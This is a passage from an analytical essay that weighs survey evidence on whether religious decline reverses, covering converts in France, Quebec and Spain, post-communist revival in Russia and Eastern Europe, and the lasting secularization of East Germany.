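It is also uncertain how many converts will stay. In a 2026 survey by the French bishops, 90 percent of newly baptised Catholics said they attended Mass at least monthly, but they had only just joined. Religion Watch's *A baptismal renewal in French Catholicism?* (2026) summarises the historian Guillaume Cuchet's argument that a significant proportion of converts drift away because they lack Catholic families and communities to support them. Cuchet adds that France has had similar rebounds before, and that none reversed the decline. The sociologist Yann Raison du Cleuziou sees no return of religion in the statistics. He thinks Catholicism has become more visible, and to some people more attractive, because it is now a minority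 faith.

Some of the converts Cuchet describes are immigrants from outside Europe, and some are reacting to Islam, either as a rival or as an example of devotion to imitate. Others come from Catholic families that had stopped baptising their children, and want to recover a family tradition. Marie-Hélène Robert, a theologian in Lyon who sponsors converts, has likewise met people influenced by a grandparent's faith. Converts with these family ties are the nearest thing in France to a reversal of voluntary secularization. Their conversions suggest that a family can keep some connection to religion for a generation after it stops practising, though that connection presumably weakens once the grandparents die.

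In the Netherlands, adult baptisms rose by 575 and infant baptisms by 475 in 2024, but the number of Dutch Catholics has fallen by about 2 percent a year since 2020.

### Converts and newcomers in Quebec

Adult baptisms have risen markedly in Quebec too, according to the Archdiocese of Montreal's *Adult Baptisms on the Rise*, which gives no figures. It describes the people seeking baptism as international students, newcomers to Canada and young adults in search of meaning. A student from abroad who is baptized in Montreal adds to the Church in Quebec but does not reverse Quebec's religious decline, because neither she nor her family took part in it.

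Quebec would need a very large number of new or returning Catholics to offset the recent losses. Between 2011 and 2021, the Catholic share of its population fell by about two percentage points a year, and one point is more than 80,000 people.

Baptisms are a poor measure of any return to religion among Quebecers who stopped going to Mass in the 1960s and 1970s, because most of them had been baptised as infants and the Church does not baptise anyone twice. Their return would show up in Mass attendance but might not show up in the census, since many never stopped calling themselves Catholic. Baptisms are more informative about Quebecers born since about 2000, many of whom were not baptised as infants. A rise in baptisms among those whose grandparents stopped going to Mass would suggest the kind of return that Cuchet describes in France. To detect it, the dioceses would have to publish converts'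 birthplaces as well as their number.

### Young Catholics in Spain

Spain has the largest reported change. A survey by the SM Foundation, which a Catholic religious order established, found that 45 percent of people aged 15 to 29 called themselves Catholic in 2025, up from 31.6 percent in 2020. Colsy, who reports the result, doesn't give the sample's size or explain how the foundation selected it, which is reason enough for caution after the British episode.

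The increase is also surprisingly fast. People aged 15 to 24 in 2020 were 20 to 29 in 2025, so they made up about two thirds of the group in the later survey. If 31.6 percent of them were Catholic both times, about 72 percent of the new 15-to-19-year-olds would have to be Catholic to bring the average up to 45 percent. That is hard to believe, so either many young adults changed their answer within five years, a strong period effect, or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. Immigration from Catholic countries could account for part of the rise.

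A 2026 government poll in Catalonia offers some independent support. In face-to-face interviews with 2,000 people, 40.9 percent of those aged 18 to 24 identified as Catholic, compared with 34.6 percent of those aged 25 to 34, according to The Pillar's *Catalonia poll suggests young adults are bucking secular trend* (2026). Even a small difference in this direction would be notable, because it reverses the usual European pattern. But each of these two age groups probably had only about 200 people, so a gap of six points could easily be chance. Among Catalans of all ages, the Catholic share was 55.7 percent in 2015 and 53.4 percent in 2025.

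There is little sign so far that religious practice has risen with affiliation. The 45 percent figure for Spain combines practising and non-practising Catholics, and Colsy notes that Mass attendance has declined steadily for decades, especially among the young. In the same survey, 38.4 percent called religion quite or very important, but many of the young people who identified with a religion also believed in karma or reincarnation. Adult baptisms reportedly rose by about 13 percent in 2024, to 13,323. The Spanish rise may be a return to cultural Catholicism.

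### What would count as a rebound

The British upturn lasted about a decade, so anyone who counted a five-year rise as a rebound would have declared the decline over in the early 1950s. Twenty years is a more reasonable minimum, because by then the children of the first converts are adults and surveys can show whether they have kept their parents' religion. No increase that began in the 2020s can meet that standard before the 2040s.

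The rise should also be large compared with the loss. Monthly attendance in Quebec would have to rise from 14 to 31 percent to recover half its loss since 1986. In Britain, a rise in weekly attendance from 5 to 8 percent would only restore the 2018 level, so it would count as recovery from the pandemic, not from secularization. Even a smaller rise of three or four points in Quebec would be the first sustained increase since the 1960s if several large random-sample surveys using the same method confirmed it, and would show that the decline was at least slightly reversible.

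Immigration and large religious families can raise church attendance even if nobody who left comes back. A reversal would appear as rising attendance among native-born people who had lapsed, or among their children and grandchildren. The best evidence would come from surveys that record people's birthplace, upbringing and current attendance.

None of the cases since 1945 meets these conditions. The French converts are genuine but few, and the Spanish survey shows a large increase in affiliation but does not show one in religious practice. Spain would be the most important exception to the general pattern if a random-sample survey found the same increase, and if those young Catholics were still going to Mass in their thirties and taking their children with them.

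## How much religion returned after communism?

In Russia, the share of adults who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31 percent in 1991 to 72 percent in 2008, according to survey figures in Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe*. There has been no comparable rise in Quebec or Western Europe since 1945. But far fewer Russians started going to church than started calling themselves Orthodox, and some other formerly communist countries became less religious over the same years.

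### How communist governments suppressed religion

The Soviet campaign began earliest and lasted longest. Within about a decade, the authorities destroyed or seized most of the property of the country's main religions, according to Froese's *Dreams of Secularization* (2008). They closed Orthodox, Catholic and Islamic schools, taught "scientific atheism" in state schools, and invented Soviet weddings, funerals and baptisms with "the proletariat" in place of God. Most of Eastern Europe came under communist rule only after the Second World War and stayed under it for about four decades. Molteni's *Religious Change among Cohorts in Eastern Europe* describes how communist governments kept believers out of the officer corps, the media and industrial management, jailed rebellious clergy, and turned some churches into warehouses and restaurants. Persecution was less intense in Bulgaria, and communist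 governments generally relaxed their control from the 1970s. In Poland, the Catholic Church remained strong enough to help bring down the regime.

### Affiliation

*Secularization, Individualization, or (Re)vitalization* (Müller 2011) compares surveys from about 1990 and about 2008 in 18 formerly communist societies. The table gives its figures for nine of them. A few of the starting figures for belief come from the mid-1990s, so they may miss a rise in the early 1990s.

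| Country | Belong to a religion | Believe in God | Attend services at least monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 34% to 64% | 35% to 71% | 6% to 15% |
| Bulgaria | 33% to 74% | 36% to 68% | 9% to 16% |
| Romania | 94% to 98% | 89% to 95% | 31% to 50% |
| Latvia | 36% to 61% | 67% to 71% | 9% to 12% |
| Estonia | 13% to 23% | 46% to 46% | 9% to 9% |
| Lithuania | 63% to 86% | 73% to 71% | 27% to 29% |
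| Poland | 96% to 95% | 95% to 95% | 84% to 72% |
| Hungary | 58% to 55% | 58% to 67% | 20% to 16% |
| Czech Republic | 41% to 30% | 31% to 30% | 12% to 10% |

Religious affiliation roughly doubled in historically Orthodox Russia and Bulgaria, but changed little or fell in most Catholic countries. Pew Research Center suggests that many Poles and Hungarians had kept their Catholic identity under communism, so fewer people were left to return to it afterwards. That cannot explain the Czech Republic, where the Catholic share was only 44 percent in 1991 and fell to 21 percent by 2015–16. Sources disagree about Lithuania, where Müller's figures show a large increase in affiliation but Pew reports a decline in the Catholic share of the population.

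The Russian figure also depends heavily on how interviewers ask about religion. In the survey that found 72 percent in 2008, they showed people a list of religions and asked which was theirs. In the European Social Survey, they first ask whether a person has a religion, and only those who say yes choose one. Pew Research Center notes that between 40 and 50 percent of Russians called themselves Orthodox in that survey from 2006 to 2012. Perhaps a quarter of Russian adults, then, would pick "Orthodox" from a list but would not say they have a religion if asked that first. Both kinds of survey show that the Orthodox share had stopped growing by about 2006.

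In the broadest survey of the region, Pew interviewed more than 25,000 adults face to face in 18 countries between June 2015 and July 2016. In the typical Orthodox-majority country, 70 percent said that being Orthodox was important to truly belonging to the nation. In Catholic-majority countries, 57 percent said the same of being Catholic. In France, by comparison, 23 percent thought that being Christian was important to being French. For many Russians, calling themselves Orthodox is partly a way of saying they are Russian.

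### Belief

Most people in the region say they believe in God. The median across Pew's 18 countries was 86 percent. Georgia was highest at 99 percent, and only the Czech Republic (29 percent) and Estonia (44 percent) were below half. In Müller's data, belief doubled in Russia and nearly doubled in Bulgaria, though part of that increase may have come from people who stopped hiding their faith.

The content of this belief is often vague. Among the more religious countries Müller studied, Poland was the only one where most believers had the traditional Christian idea of a personal God. In the others, they more often believed in some higher power. In a survey from 2000, 49 percent of Russians put at least some trust in faith healers and 47 percent in astrology. Pew found that fewer people believed in specific Christian doctrines than in God, with medians of 59 percent for heaven and 54 percent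 for hell.

Müller also argues that people's answers to a yes-or-no question about God partly reflect which group they feel they belong to, not only what they believe. In Poland, 43 percent of people who were sceptical that any God or higher power exists still belonged to a church. If he is right, the rise in belief and the rise in affiliation reflect the same change to some extent.

### Practice

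Religious practice recovered least. In Pew's survey, a median of 10 percent of Orthodox Christians said they attended church weekly, compared with 25 percent of Catholics, according to Christianity Today (2017). Only 7 percent of all Russians did. Pew Research Center's *Religious commitment and practices* puts weekly attendance at an unusually high 41 percent of adults in Poland, but at roughly 10 percent or lower in half of the countries. Daily prayer was also uncommon, at 17 percent in Russia and 27 percent in Poland, compared with 55 percent in the United States.

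Survey results seem to conflict on whether Russian churchgoing rose. In Müller's table, monthly attendance went from 6 to 15 percent. But the New Russia Barometer, another survey series, found almost no change, with 11 percent in 1993 and 12 percent in 2007. The Barometer figures cover only people with a religion, which may explain much of the difference. If a third of adults have a religion and 11 percent of them attend monthly, nearly 4 percent of all adults attend. If two thirds have a religion and 12 percent of them attend, the share is 8 percent. The number of churchgoers can therefore double while attendance among people with a religion barely changes. On this reading, a minority of the Russians who began calling themselves Orthodox also began going to church.

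Weekly attendance may be an unfair test of Orthodox Christians, because their Church, unlike the Catholic Church, does not require it. A median of 94 percent of Orthodox Christians light a candle when they visit a church, and large majorities keep icons at home. But about a third of Russians with no religion also have icons or other holy figures at home, so these customs don't require much commitment. Orthodox Christians are again well below Catholics on more demanding practices. A median of 38 percent take communion at least sometimes, compared with 64 percent of Catholics, and 27 percent fast during Lent, compared with 54 percent of Catholics.

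Greece is Orthodox but never had a communist government, and Pew found the same combination there of strong national attachment to the Church and relatively little practice. Low attendance in Russia or Serbia may therefore be partly due to Orthodox tradition as well as to decades of repression. Even a full religious recovery in an Orthodox country might never have brought attendance to Polish levels.

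Few parents are preparing their children to be more observant than themselves. In Russia and Ukraine, only 11 percent of Orthodox Christians said their children ever received religious instruction outside the home.

### Was the revival among the young?

The recovery could have been a period effect or a cohort effect, in which a new generation grows up more religious than its parents. Andrew Greeley argued for a cohort effect, describing a U-shaped curve in which the oldest and youngest people believed more than the generation in between, which had grown up under communism. If he was right, the recovery should strengthen as that generation dies. The findings of later studies were mostly less favourable to religion.

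Voas and Doebler used the 1990, 1999 and 2008 rounds of the European Values Study to follow groups of people born in the same decade. They measured religiosity by averaging the importance of God, the importance of religion, whether people called themselves religious, and monthly attendance. In the formerly communist countries, the same birth groups were generally more religious in later surveys (an upward period effect), but younger groups were still less religious than older ones (a downward cohort effect).

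A hypothetical country shows how these effects combine. In 1990, 60 percent of its old people, 50 percent of its middle-aged and 40 percent of its young are religious, an average of 50 percent. Each generation is 10 points less religious than the one before, but the end of communism permanently raises every generation's figure by 15 points. A generation later, the figures are 65, 55 and 45 percent. The average has risen to 55 percent, and observers report a revival. After another generation, the figures are 55, 45 and 35 percent, and the average is 45 percent, lower than in 1990. It falls because the increase happens only once, while each new generation is still less religious than the last. Voas and Doebler therefore expect religion in these countries to decline in the long run unless something changes.

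The same surveys also show religiosity rising during the 1990s in Scandinavia and Portugal, where Voas and Doebler know of no other evidence for a rise. Among people born in the 1960s, the share who called religion important apparently jumped from 38 to 83 percent, which they find hard to believe. A fault in the 1990 surveys could have exaggerated the rise in the East as well. They think a real increase is more plausible there because there was an obvious reason for one, but that judgement is based on history rather than the surveys.

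Molteni used the same survey programme but compared people by exact year of birth. His sample had 39,257 people born after 1930 in 12 formerly communist countries. He measured practice as the chance of attending church in a given week, and counted people as believers only if they believed in God, heaven and hell. He fitted a separate straight line to each of four birth periods, so the trend could change direction between them.

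Religious practice fell with each successive birth group, by roughly 17 percentage points in total between people born in 1930 and those born in 1985, and then levelled off. Belief fell by about 10 points between those born in 1930 and 1955, rose by about 13 points up to those born in 1985, and then dropped by about 10 points among people born in the next five years. Molteni suggests that declaring belief had been a way for people to distance themselves from the communist regime, and that those who grew up after it ended no longer needed to.

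These results do not fully support the U-shaped curve. Belief began to rise among people born in the late 1950s and 1960s, who grew up under communism, though in its milder phase. The steep drop at the end comes from people who were 18 to 24 when interviewed, an age at which religious habits are often unsettled. Molteni also pooled surveys from different years, and the younger groups appear mainly in the later ones, so some of the apparent rise between generations could be the period effect that Voas and Doebler found.

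The trends differed by religious tradition. In the Orthodox countries, belief levelled off among the youngest people instead of dropping clearly, and practice rose slightly. Northmore-Ball and Evans also found revival in Orthodox countries and secularization in Catholic ones. In earlier work on Russia, they considered the Orthodox resurgence there a robust exception to Western European trends. Molteni explains that this work implies a genuine reawakening should appear in the generation that matured after communism. By that test, Molteni's results support a small revival of churchgoing in Russia and Bulgaria. Practice also rose among Poland's youngest adults, but later surveys suggest that the rise did not last.

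### Young adults since 2008

*Secularization or Revival; Polarization or Convergence*, by Pereira Coutinho, Burkimsher and Clements, is the newest comparison and uses European Values Study data up to 2017–21 on people aged 18 to 35 in 24 countries across eastern and western Europe. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 60 on prayer, attendance, beliefs about God and the importance of religion, then called roughly the top fifth of all respondents religious and the bottom fifth secular.

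Pereira Coutinho and colleagues report what they call a bounce in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Romania and mainly Catholic Slovakia. Between 1999–2001 and 2008–10, the odds that a young adult in these countries was religious rose by 20 percent, and the odds of being secular fell by 35 percent, after allowing for sex, education and marital status. By 2017–21 both had returned almost to where they started. The researchers write that the revival has continued in some Orthodox countries, but their figures for the six countries together fit a plateau better. Much of the post-communist rise had already taken place by around 2000, and those early gains lasted for the next twenty years but did not grow overall.

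The other formerly communist countries no longer form a distinct group. Young adults in Poland, Lithuania and Estonia became less religious, as they did in Italy, Portugal and Austria. In Hungary, Croatia, Latvia and the Czech Republic, the religious share held steady while in most cases the secular share grew, much as in Britain and France.

Russians' survey answers about religion have also become harder to interpret. *The Second Stage of the "Religious Revival" in Russia* (2025) dates the end of growth in personal religiosity to about 2012, when Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency and drew closer to the Orthodox Church. Since then Russia has made it a crime to offend believers' feelings, prosecuted Jehovah's Witnesses as extremists, and added a mention of faith in God to its constitution. Russians may now have some reason to profess faith to an interviewer, which Soviet citizens had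 reason to hide. A further rise in the share who call themselves Orthodox would therefore be weaker evidence of a voluntary return to religion than the rise of the 1990s was.

### Did hardship bring people back?

Communist rule and the economic security that came with it ended at almost the same time. Prices rose, jobs disappeared, and war broke out in Yugoslavia and parts of the former Soviet Union. Perhaps people turned to religion because their lives had become precarious rather than because the state had stopped punishing them for it.

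Norris and Inglehart's general theory, as Voas and Doebler summarise it, is that religious commitment throughout the world is greatest where people have the least "existential security", the sense that their survival is not in doubt. This fits the view that modern medicine and the welfare state have taken over some of religion's functions.

Müller's comparison of 18 societies gives this some support. Poorer countries strongly tended to have a larger share of people who believed in God (the correlation between income per person and belief was −0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1). Religion also grew most where the 1990s went badly, as in Russia, Bulgaria, Romania, Serbia and Croatia. It grew little or not at all in Slovenia and Estonia, which recovered sooner, and secularization went further in the Czech Republic and East Germany.

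Around 1990, Russia and the Czech Republic had almost the same share of believers, 35 and 31 percent. Both then stopped repressing religion. By 2008 the share was 71 percent in Russia and 30 percent in the Czech Republic. The end of repression cannot by itself explain such different outcomes. Russia's far deeper economic crisis might, and so might national history. Russians could treat Orthodoxy as part of their nation's past, whereas many Czechs remembered the Catholic Church as a privileged partner of foreign rulers. Pew Research Center traces Czech resentment of the Church to the burning of the reformer Jan Hus in 1415 and the forced return to Catholicism in the seventeenth century.

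The insecurity theory also has weaknesses. Müller found no link between national income and church attendance, although people who need help or company would presumably go to church for it. His correlations also compare how religious countries are, not how much they changed, and with only 18 cases he could not separate the effect of poverty from that of related factors. The poorer countries were mostly Orthodox, and several had lived under Soviet repression the longest. If hardship alone had driven the revival, religion should also have declined as living standards recovered in the 2000s, yet the Orthodox share of the population in Russia, Bulgaria and Ukraine held steady from about 2006. However, people may keep a religious label they took up in a crisis.

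A third theory predicts that once governments lift restrictions, churches will compete for members and religion will thrive as a result, most of all where there are many churches. Müller found nearly the reverse, with religion growing in countries such as Russia and Romania, where one traditional church dominated. Müller also found no relationship between any measure of current state regulation and how religious people were. Those measures do not capture how harsh the earlier repression was, so the finding does not show whether lifting it mattered.

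Pereira Coutinho and colleagues favour an explanation that combines the end of state oppression with a severe crisis in which people found reassurance in the Orthodox Church. This seems the most reasonable explanation, because the end of repression made it safe to be religious everywhere, but large numbers of people turned to religion mainly where they were insecure and the national church offered them an identity. The Russian rebound is therefore weaker evidence that forced change reverses itself, since hardship and nationalism also contributed to it. Without the collapse of the 1990s, more of Eastern Europe might have remained largely secular, as the Czech Republic did.

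### Rebounds to a low level

A country can have a religious revival and still be less religious than one where religion has been declining for decades. In 2008, after the revival, 15 percent of Russians attended services at least monthly, compared with 17 percent of Quebecers in 2011, after half a century of decline. Around the same time, 64 percent of Russians had a religious affiliation, compared with 88 percent of Quebecers. Even among Quebec Catholics who rarely went to Mass, 89 percent told Bibby in 2005 that they believed in God, compared with 71 percent of all Russians in 2008. Canadians overstate their attendance, so actual attendance in Quebec was probably lower. Still, Quebec looks at least as religious as Russia on all three measures.

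In 2015–16, 7 percent of Russians went to services weekly, close to the 8 percent of British adults who said in 2018 that they went to a Christian service every week. Monthly attendance in Bulgaria and Hungary was near Quebec's 2008 level, while in Estonia and the Czech Republic it was well below that level.

Young adults in the East are not uniformly secular, however. In the latest European Values Study data, all six Orthodox countries ranked in the more religious half of Europe, while Britain and the Protestant countries of Scandinavia ranked lowest. In Romania, monthly attendance rose from 31 to 50 percent by 2008.

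Poland had the highest level of religious practice but no rebound, because communist rule had never emptied its churches. Monthly attendance fell from 84 to 72 percent in the first two decades of religious freedom, and young adults have since become markedly less religious.

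## What does divided Germany show about force and permanence?

Germany offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether forced religious change reverses itself. From 1949 to 1989 it was split into two states. The German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in the East, pressed people to give up religion, while West Germany guaranteed religious freedom. Both inherited the same language, recent history and two main churches. Germany reunified as a democracy in 1990, so East Germans have been free of that pressure for more than 35 years.

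Social scientists call the division of Germany a natural experiment because it exposed one of two similar groups to coerced atheism, a treatment that no researcher could impose. Stolz and colleagues analysed it in a 2020 study using church records and surveys. If forced change tends to reverse, religion should have recovered in the East after 1990, or at least declined more slowly there than in the West.

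### Pressure on careers and children

The GDR's constitution promised freedom of religion, but the ruling party considered the churches its ideological enemy. Some of its harshest measures came early. In 1952 Erich Honecker, who ran youth policy and later led the country, accused the Junge Gemeinde, a church youth organisation, of spying for the Americans. About 300 of its members lost their school places, according to Plough's *Why We're Still Atheists* (2024), an essay by a writer born in East Germany in 1985. After Soviet troops put down a popular uprising in June 1953, the Soviet Union demanded a softer approach.

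From then on the GDR relied mainly on quieter threats to believers' careers and their children's education, which gave even devout parents a reason to stop taking their children to church.

The state also filled children's time. Religious education lost its status as a full school subject in 1946 and gradually disappeared from state schools, so the churches taught it on their own premises. Socialist ideology pervaded morning lessons, and pupils could spend the afternoon with the Pioneers or, from age 14, the Free German Youth. By the late 1980s more than 90 percent of East German women had jobs, and the state looked after their children for much of the day.

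The most effective replacement for a church ritual was the Jugendweihe, or "youth consecration", a secular coming-of-age ceremony that the party introduced in 1954. Children took part at 14, around Easter, when Protestants held confirmations. After a year of instruction, they gathered with their families in a public building, pledged allegiance to the state and received a book. Afterward, adults addressed them with *Sie*, the formal word for "you", and often let them drink their first glass of alcohol.

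Few families at first chose the Jugendweihe, the state's alternative to confirmation. In 1958 the party put heavy pressure on them through schools, workplaces and leisure organisations. Officials singled out and ridiculed those who refused, and often kept them out of higher education. Stolz and colleagues report that 74 percent of 14-year-olds took part in 1958 and 99 percent in 1960. The share who were confirmed fell from around 80 percent in the early 1950s to 33 percent in 1958. Both churches at first refused their own ceremony to anyone who went through the state's, but the Protestants later gave in and allowed young people to have both.

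### How far religion fell

In 1950, 7.6 percent of East Germans and 3.7 percent of West Germans had no religion. By 1990, the shares were 69.3 percent in the East and 11 or 12 percent in the West.

Part of the change came from adults leaving the churches. Before 1945, people in the two regions left at almost the same rate. Stolz and colleagues (2021) found that in the 1950s and 1960s, East Germans were ten times as likely to leave as West Germans. Unusually, less educated East Germans were more likely to leave than better educated ones. This is surprising if threats to careers drove people out, since professionals presumably had the most to lose by staying.

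The larger change was among children. East German churches baptised 85.8 percent of the babies born in 1950 but only 28.3 percent of those born in 1970. In West Germany the share declined slowly. The share of East Germans who said they had never had a religion rose from 31.6 percent among those born in the 1940s to 77.4 percent among those born in the 1960s.

To find out how pressure in the 1950s could still affect churchgoing decades later, Stolz and colleagues used surveys from 1992, 2002 and 2012 of more than 8,000 Protestants and people without a religion. They left out anyone who had grown up in one part of Germany and moved to the other, and scored attendance from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly or more).

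West Germans scored 0.84 points higher on average. Allowing for age, sex, education, unemployment and several other characteristics hardly changed the gap, but also allowing for whether each person had a religion shrank it to 0.07 points. This method, called mediation analysis, estimates how much of the link between a cause and an outcome runs through an intermediate step. Here that step was having no religion, either because people had left the church or because they had never belonged to one.

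A simple calculation roughly reproduces the result. People without a religion scored about 1.49 points lower on attendance than otherwise similar Protestants. They made up 74 percent of the eastern sample and 23 percent of the western one, a difference of 51 percentage points. Multiplying 0.51 by 1.49 gives 0.76 points, about nine tenths of the original gap. The researchers' estimate is 0.77 points, or 92 percent of the gap. They found almost the same percentage for belief in God.

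The result for belief is more informative than the result for attendance, because people without a religion rarely go to church anywhere. If many East Germans had left the church only on paper and kept their faith in private, disbelief would have been less common among those without a religion. In the surveys, 55 percent of East Germans believed in neither God nor a higher power, compared with 16 percent of West Germans. Preference falsification therefore seems to have played little part by 1992.

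Mediation analysis cannot show that the state caused people to leave the church, and some unmeasured trait could have made people less likely both to belong and to believe. The main evidence that the state was responsible is the timing. Departures and Jugendweihe ceremonies surged, and confirmations collapsed, just when state pressure was greatest.

### Why religion did not return

East Germans did not return to church in any lasting way after 1990, although the Protestant churches had sheltered the peace and environmental movements in the 1980s and opponents of the regime had filled their buildings before it fell. Most of these people had come for the politics. Departures from the eastern churches peaked just after the GDR collapsed, mainly because people wanted to avoid paying church tax. Many had probably lost touch with the church long before and left only when membership began to cost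 them money. Baptisms rose slightly and temporarily after 1990.

Most younger East Germans had no faith to return to. The essayist in Plough describes going to Israel on a school exchange meant to bring Christian, Jewish and Muslim teenagers together. The German teenagers had almost no religious upbringing, and the essayist could not explain to the others what being a Christian meant.

In *Towards a Society of Stable Nones*, Müller and Porada (2022) use the term "stable nones" for people who grew up without a religion and still have none. They surveyed East Germans about their parents' affiliation and their own. Where neither parent had belonged to a religion, 99 percent of respondents did not belong to one either. Where only one parent had, more than 80 percent had no religion as adults. Where both parents had belonged to a Christian church, just under half of respondents still did.

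These rates are close to Voas and Crockett's estimates for Britain. Once the GDR had broken religious transmission, religion could keep declining in the East without further force, as it did in Britain. Religious grandparents made up for little of the loss. Among East Germans raised religiously by their grandparents but not their parents, only about a quarter still belonged to a church.

A lack of religious teaching cannot explain why older East Germans stayed away from church. Most of those born before the war had been baptised and confirmed, and they were over 50 when the state pressure ended. Like Quebec's lapsed Catholics, they knew the religion they had left, but as a group they did not return to it. Wohlrab-Sahr's interviews suggest that many had come to find a secular view of the world convincing.

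The Jugendweihe also outlived the state that had imposed it and became an ordinary tradition for the next generation. The Plough essayist had one years after the Berlin Wall fell, when nobody had to, and looked forward to the family party, the presents and being treated as an adult. Friends who chose confirmation seemed to have nothing the essayist lacked.

The East German case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that forced change generally reverses when the force stops. The loss of religion has now outlasted the GDR by almost as long as the GDR existed. There is also no sign of a slower recovery hidden beneath the general decline. The Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of the country's main Protestant churches, analyzed a 2022 survey in EKD (2024). There, Edgar Wunder compares church membership in 2022 with the level thirty years earlier. Membership fell from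 83 to 54 percent of the population in the West and from 29 to 20 percent in the East, so each region lost about a third of its original share. If the forced part of the decline had been reversing, the eastern churches should have kept noticeably more of their members than the western ones.

### Were the two populations really alike?

The main challenge to this natural experiment is that the two regions already differed before the war. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) point out that the border was not random, because the Allies drew it along the boundaries of old states and provinces with their own histories. In 1924, left-wing parties won 41 percent of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany, compared with 25 percent in the West.

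The East was also less observant. Between 1900 and 1910, its Protestant churches recorded about 39 participations in Communion for every 100 members, compared with 55 in the West. Even neighbouring counties on either side of the future border showed a gap. Becker and colleagues quote the historian Lucian Hölscher, who suggested that weak ties to the church had prepared people there for socialism, rather than socialism weakening those ties. Some of the difference researchers found after 1990 may therefore be much older than the GDR.

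But the older difference was in religious practice and hardly in affiliation. Churches in both regions still baptised more than 80 percent of babies until 1950. Habits that had differed for half a century also cannot explain why confirmations in the East collapsed within a few years. Becker and colleagues do not recalculate communism's effect on religion, and they are certain that communism changed East Germans in some ways. Their evidence suggests that comparisons with the West exaggerate communism's effect, but not that it had none.

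The fact that religious practice was already weak may matter more for why the change lasted. An East German who went to church only at Christmas gave up little by leaving and would have had little reason to go back. The same pressure on a more devout population might have produced more resentment and a stronger return to religion.

The East was also much more Protestant. In 1925 Protestants made up 91 percent of the population in the typical eastern county but only 49 percent in the West. Stolz and colleagues tried to allow for this by leaving Catholics out of their survey analysis, but the solution is imperfect because some West Germans without a religion had presumably grown up Catholic.

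Emigration is another difficulty, because believers had more reason than others to leave. About a fifth of East Germany's population moved west before the GDR built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Stolz and colleagues calculated that even if all 3.4 million people who left between 1949 and 1961 had a religious affiliation, their departure would have raised the share of the population without one by only 1.7 percentage points. It actually rose by 17.6 points. But the calculation does not account for strength of belief. If the most committed Christians left, those who stayed may have been easier to push out of the church, and the parishes would have lost the people most likely to rebuild them in 1990.

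Other communist governments also tried to secularize their countries, usually with less success than East Germany's, and Stolz and colleagues tentatively suggest four reasons. First, East Germany was mostly Protestant, and Protestants on average practise less and identify less strongly with their church than Catholics do. Second, its government worked more systematically, pushing the churches back in small steps that created few martyrs, whereas cruder methods in Poland provoked resistance. A relatively successful economy also made the East German government's rule easier to accept. Third, Polish and Russian churches could present themselves as guardians of the nation, but Nazism had discredited German national identity too much for East German churches to do the same. Fourth, the East German churches were already weak from Nazi pressure when the communists took power. Stolz and colleagues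 think these reasons reinforced one another, though with only one such country it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### Is the West catching up without force?

West Germans have been leaving the churches in large numbers without any state pressure. In 1956, 96 percent belonged to the Catholic or the main Protestant church, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The table combines bpb's 2018 figures with earlier ones from the 2020 study. Its 2024 totals are calculated from the state-by-state figures in EKD's *Kirchenmitgliederzahlen Stand 31.12.2024* (2025). The 2018 and 2024 figures leave out Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen.

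| Year | Church members, East | Church members, West | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 92% | 96% | Stolz and colleagues |
| 1990 | 29% | 83% | Stolz and colleagues |
| 2018 | 21% | 62% | bpb |
| 2024 | 18% | 52% | EKD |

Researchers disagree about whether the two regions are converging. Pickel and Pickel (2024), in *Religiosity, non-denominationalism, and their political consequences in East and West Germany*, argue that they are, and that the East shows what the West will become. Wunder disagrees, because church membership has been shrinking at the same relative rate in both regions. The figures can support either view. The membership gap narrowed from 54 percentage points in 1990 to about 35 in 2024, but a West German is still almost three times as likely as an East German to belong to a church. The gap in points will inevitably narrow as the eastern share gets closer to zero.

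The newest figures also show similar rates of loss in East and West. In the East, Saxony's Protestant church lost 17,711 members in 2025, about 3 percent of its membership (Evangelisch-Lutherische Landeskirche Sachsens, *Landeskirche veröffentlicht Mitgliederzahlen für 2025*, 2026). In the West, Bavaria's Protestant church shrank by 2.8 percent (Evangelisch-Lutherische Kirche in Bayern, 2026). About 42,000 people left during the year and 1,710 joined. Germany's Protestant churches had 17.4 million members at the end of 2025 and its Catholic Church had 19.2 million (Evangelical Focus, *Protestants and Catholics continue to decline in Germany*, 2026). Together they had lost 1.2 million in a year.

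Few people appear to be returning to church membership in either region. Bistum Mainz's *Kirchliche Statistik 2025* (2026) reports that 307,117 Germans left the Catholic Church in 2025, while 5,443 former members returned and 2,269 people joined from outside. About 40 people left for every one who returned or joined in these ways.

The two regions still differ greatly in belief. In the 2022 survey, more than 60 percent of people in the East said they had never believed in God, compared with 24 percent in the West. A church funeral appealed to 20 percent in the East and 45 percent in the West. If anything, these figures understate the difference, because the survey counted all of Berlin, including the former West Berlin, as part of the East.

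Eastern Germans who remain in the Protestant church are now more committed than western Protestants. In 2022, 56 percent of them attended services at least several times a year, compared with 33 percent in the West. Catholics show a similar pattern. More than a tenth of members attend Sunday Mass in only six German dioceses, four of them in the East, according to rosary.team's *Number of Catholics in Germany shrunk by over half a million*.

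In 1992, soon after the persecution ended, 79 percent of eastern Protestants and 74 percent of western Protestants felt at least somewhat connected to their church. Thirty years later the figures were 82 and 62 percent, as western members lost interest while eastern members stayed much the same. Most of the gap therefore arose under freedom, and not because persecution had driven out the half-hearted and left a devout core.

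Between 2018 and 2024, the share of West Germans who belonged to a church fell by about 2.7 percent a year. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach 29 percent, the East's level in 1990, in about 2047. On this simple projection, the GDR's pressure put the East more than half a century ahead of the West, where membership was also declining, but without force.

The projection may be wrong, because the western churches still have more families to draw on than the eastern churches had in 1990. About 70 percent of western Germans born between 1985 and 2003 belong to a religion and have at least one parent who does too, according to the University of Münster's *Families play a key role in passing on religion* (2025). In the East, half of that generation grew up with non-religious parents. But Germans can leave their church at any age. If these young westerners leave as readily as their parents'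 generation has, the West could still reach the East's 1990 level by the projected date, without the state ever having discouraged churchgoing.

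## Does the use of force explain how long a change lasts?

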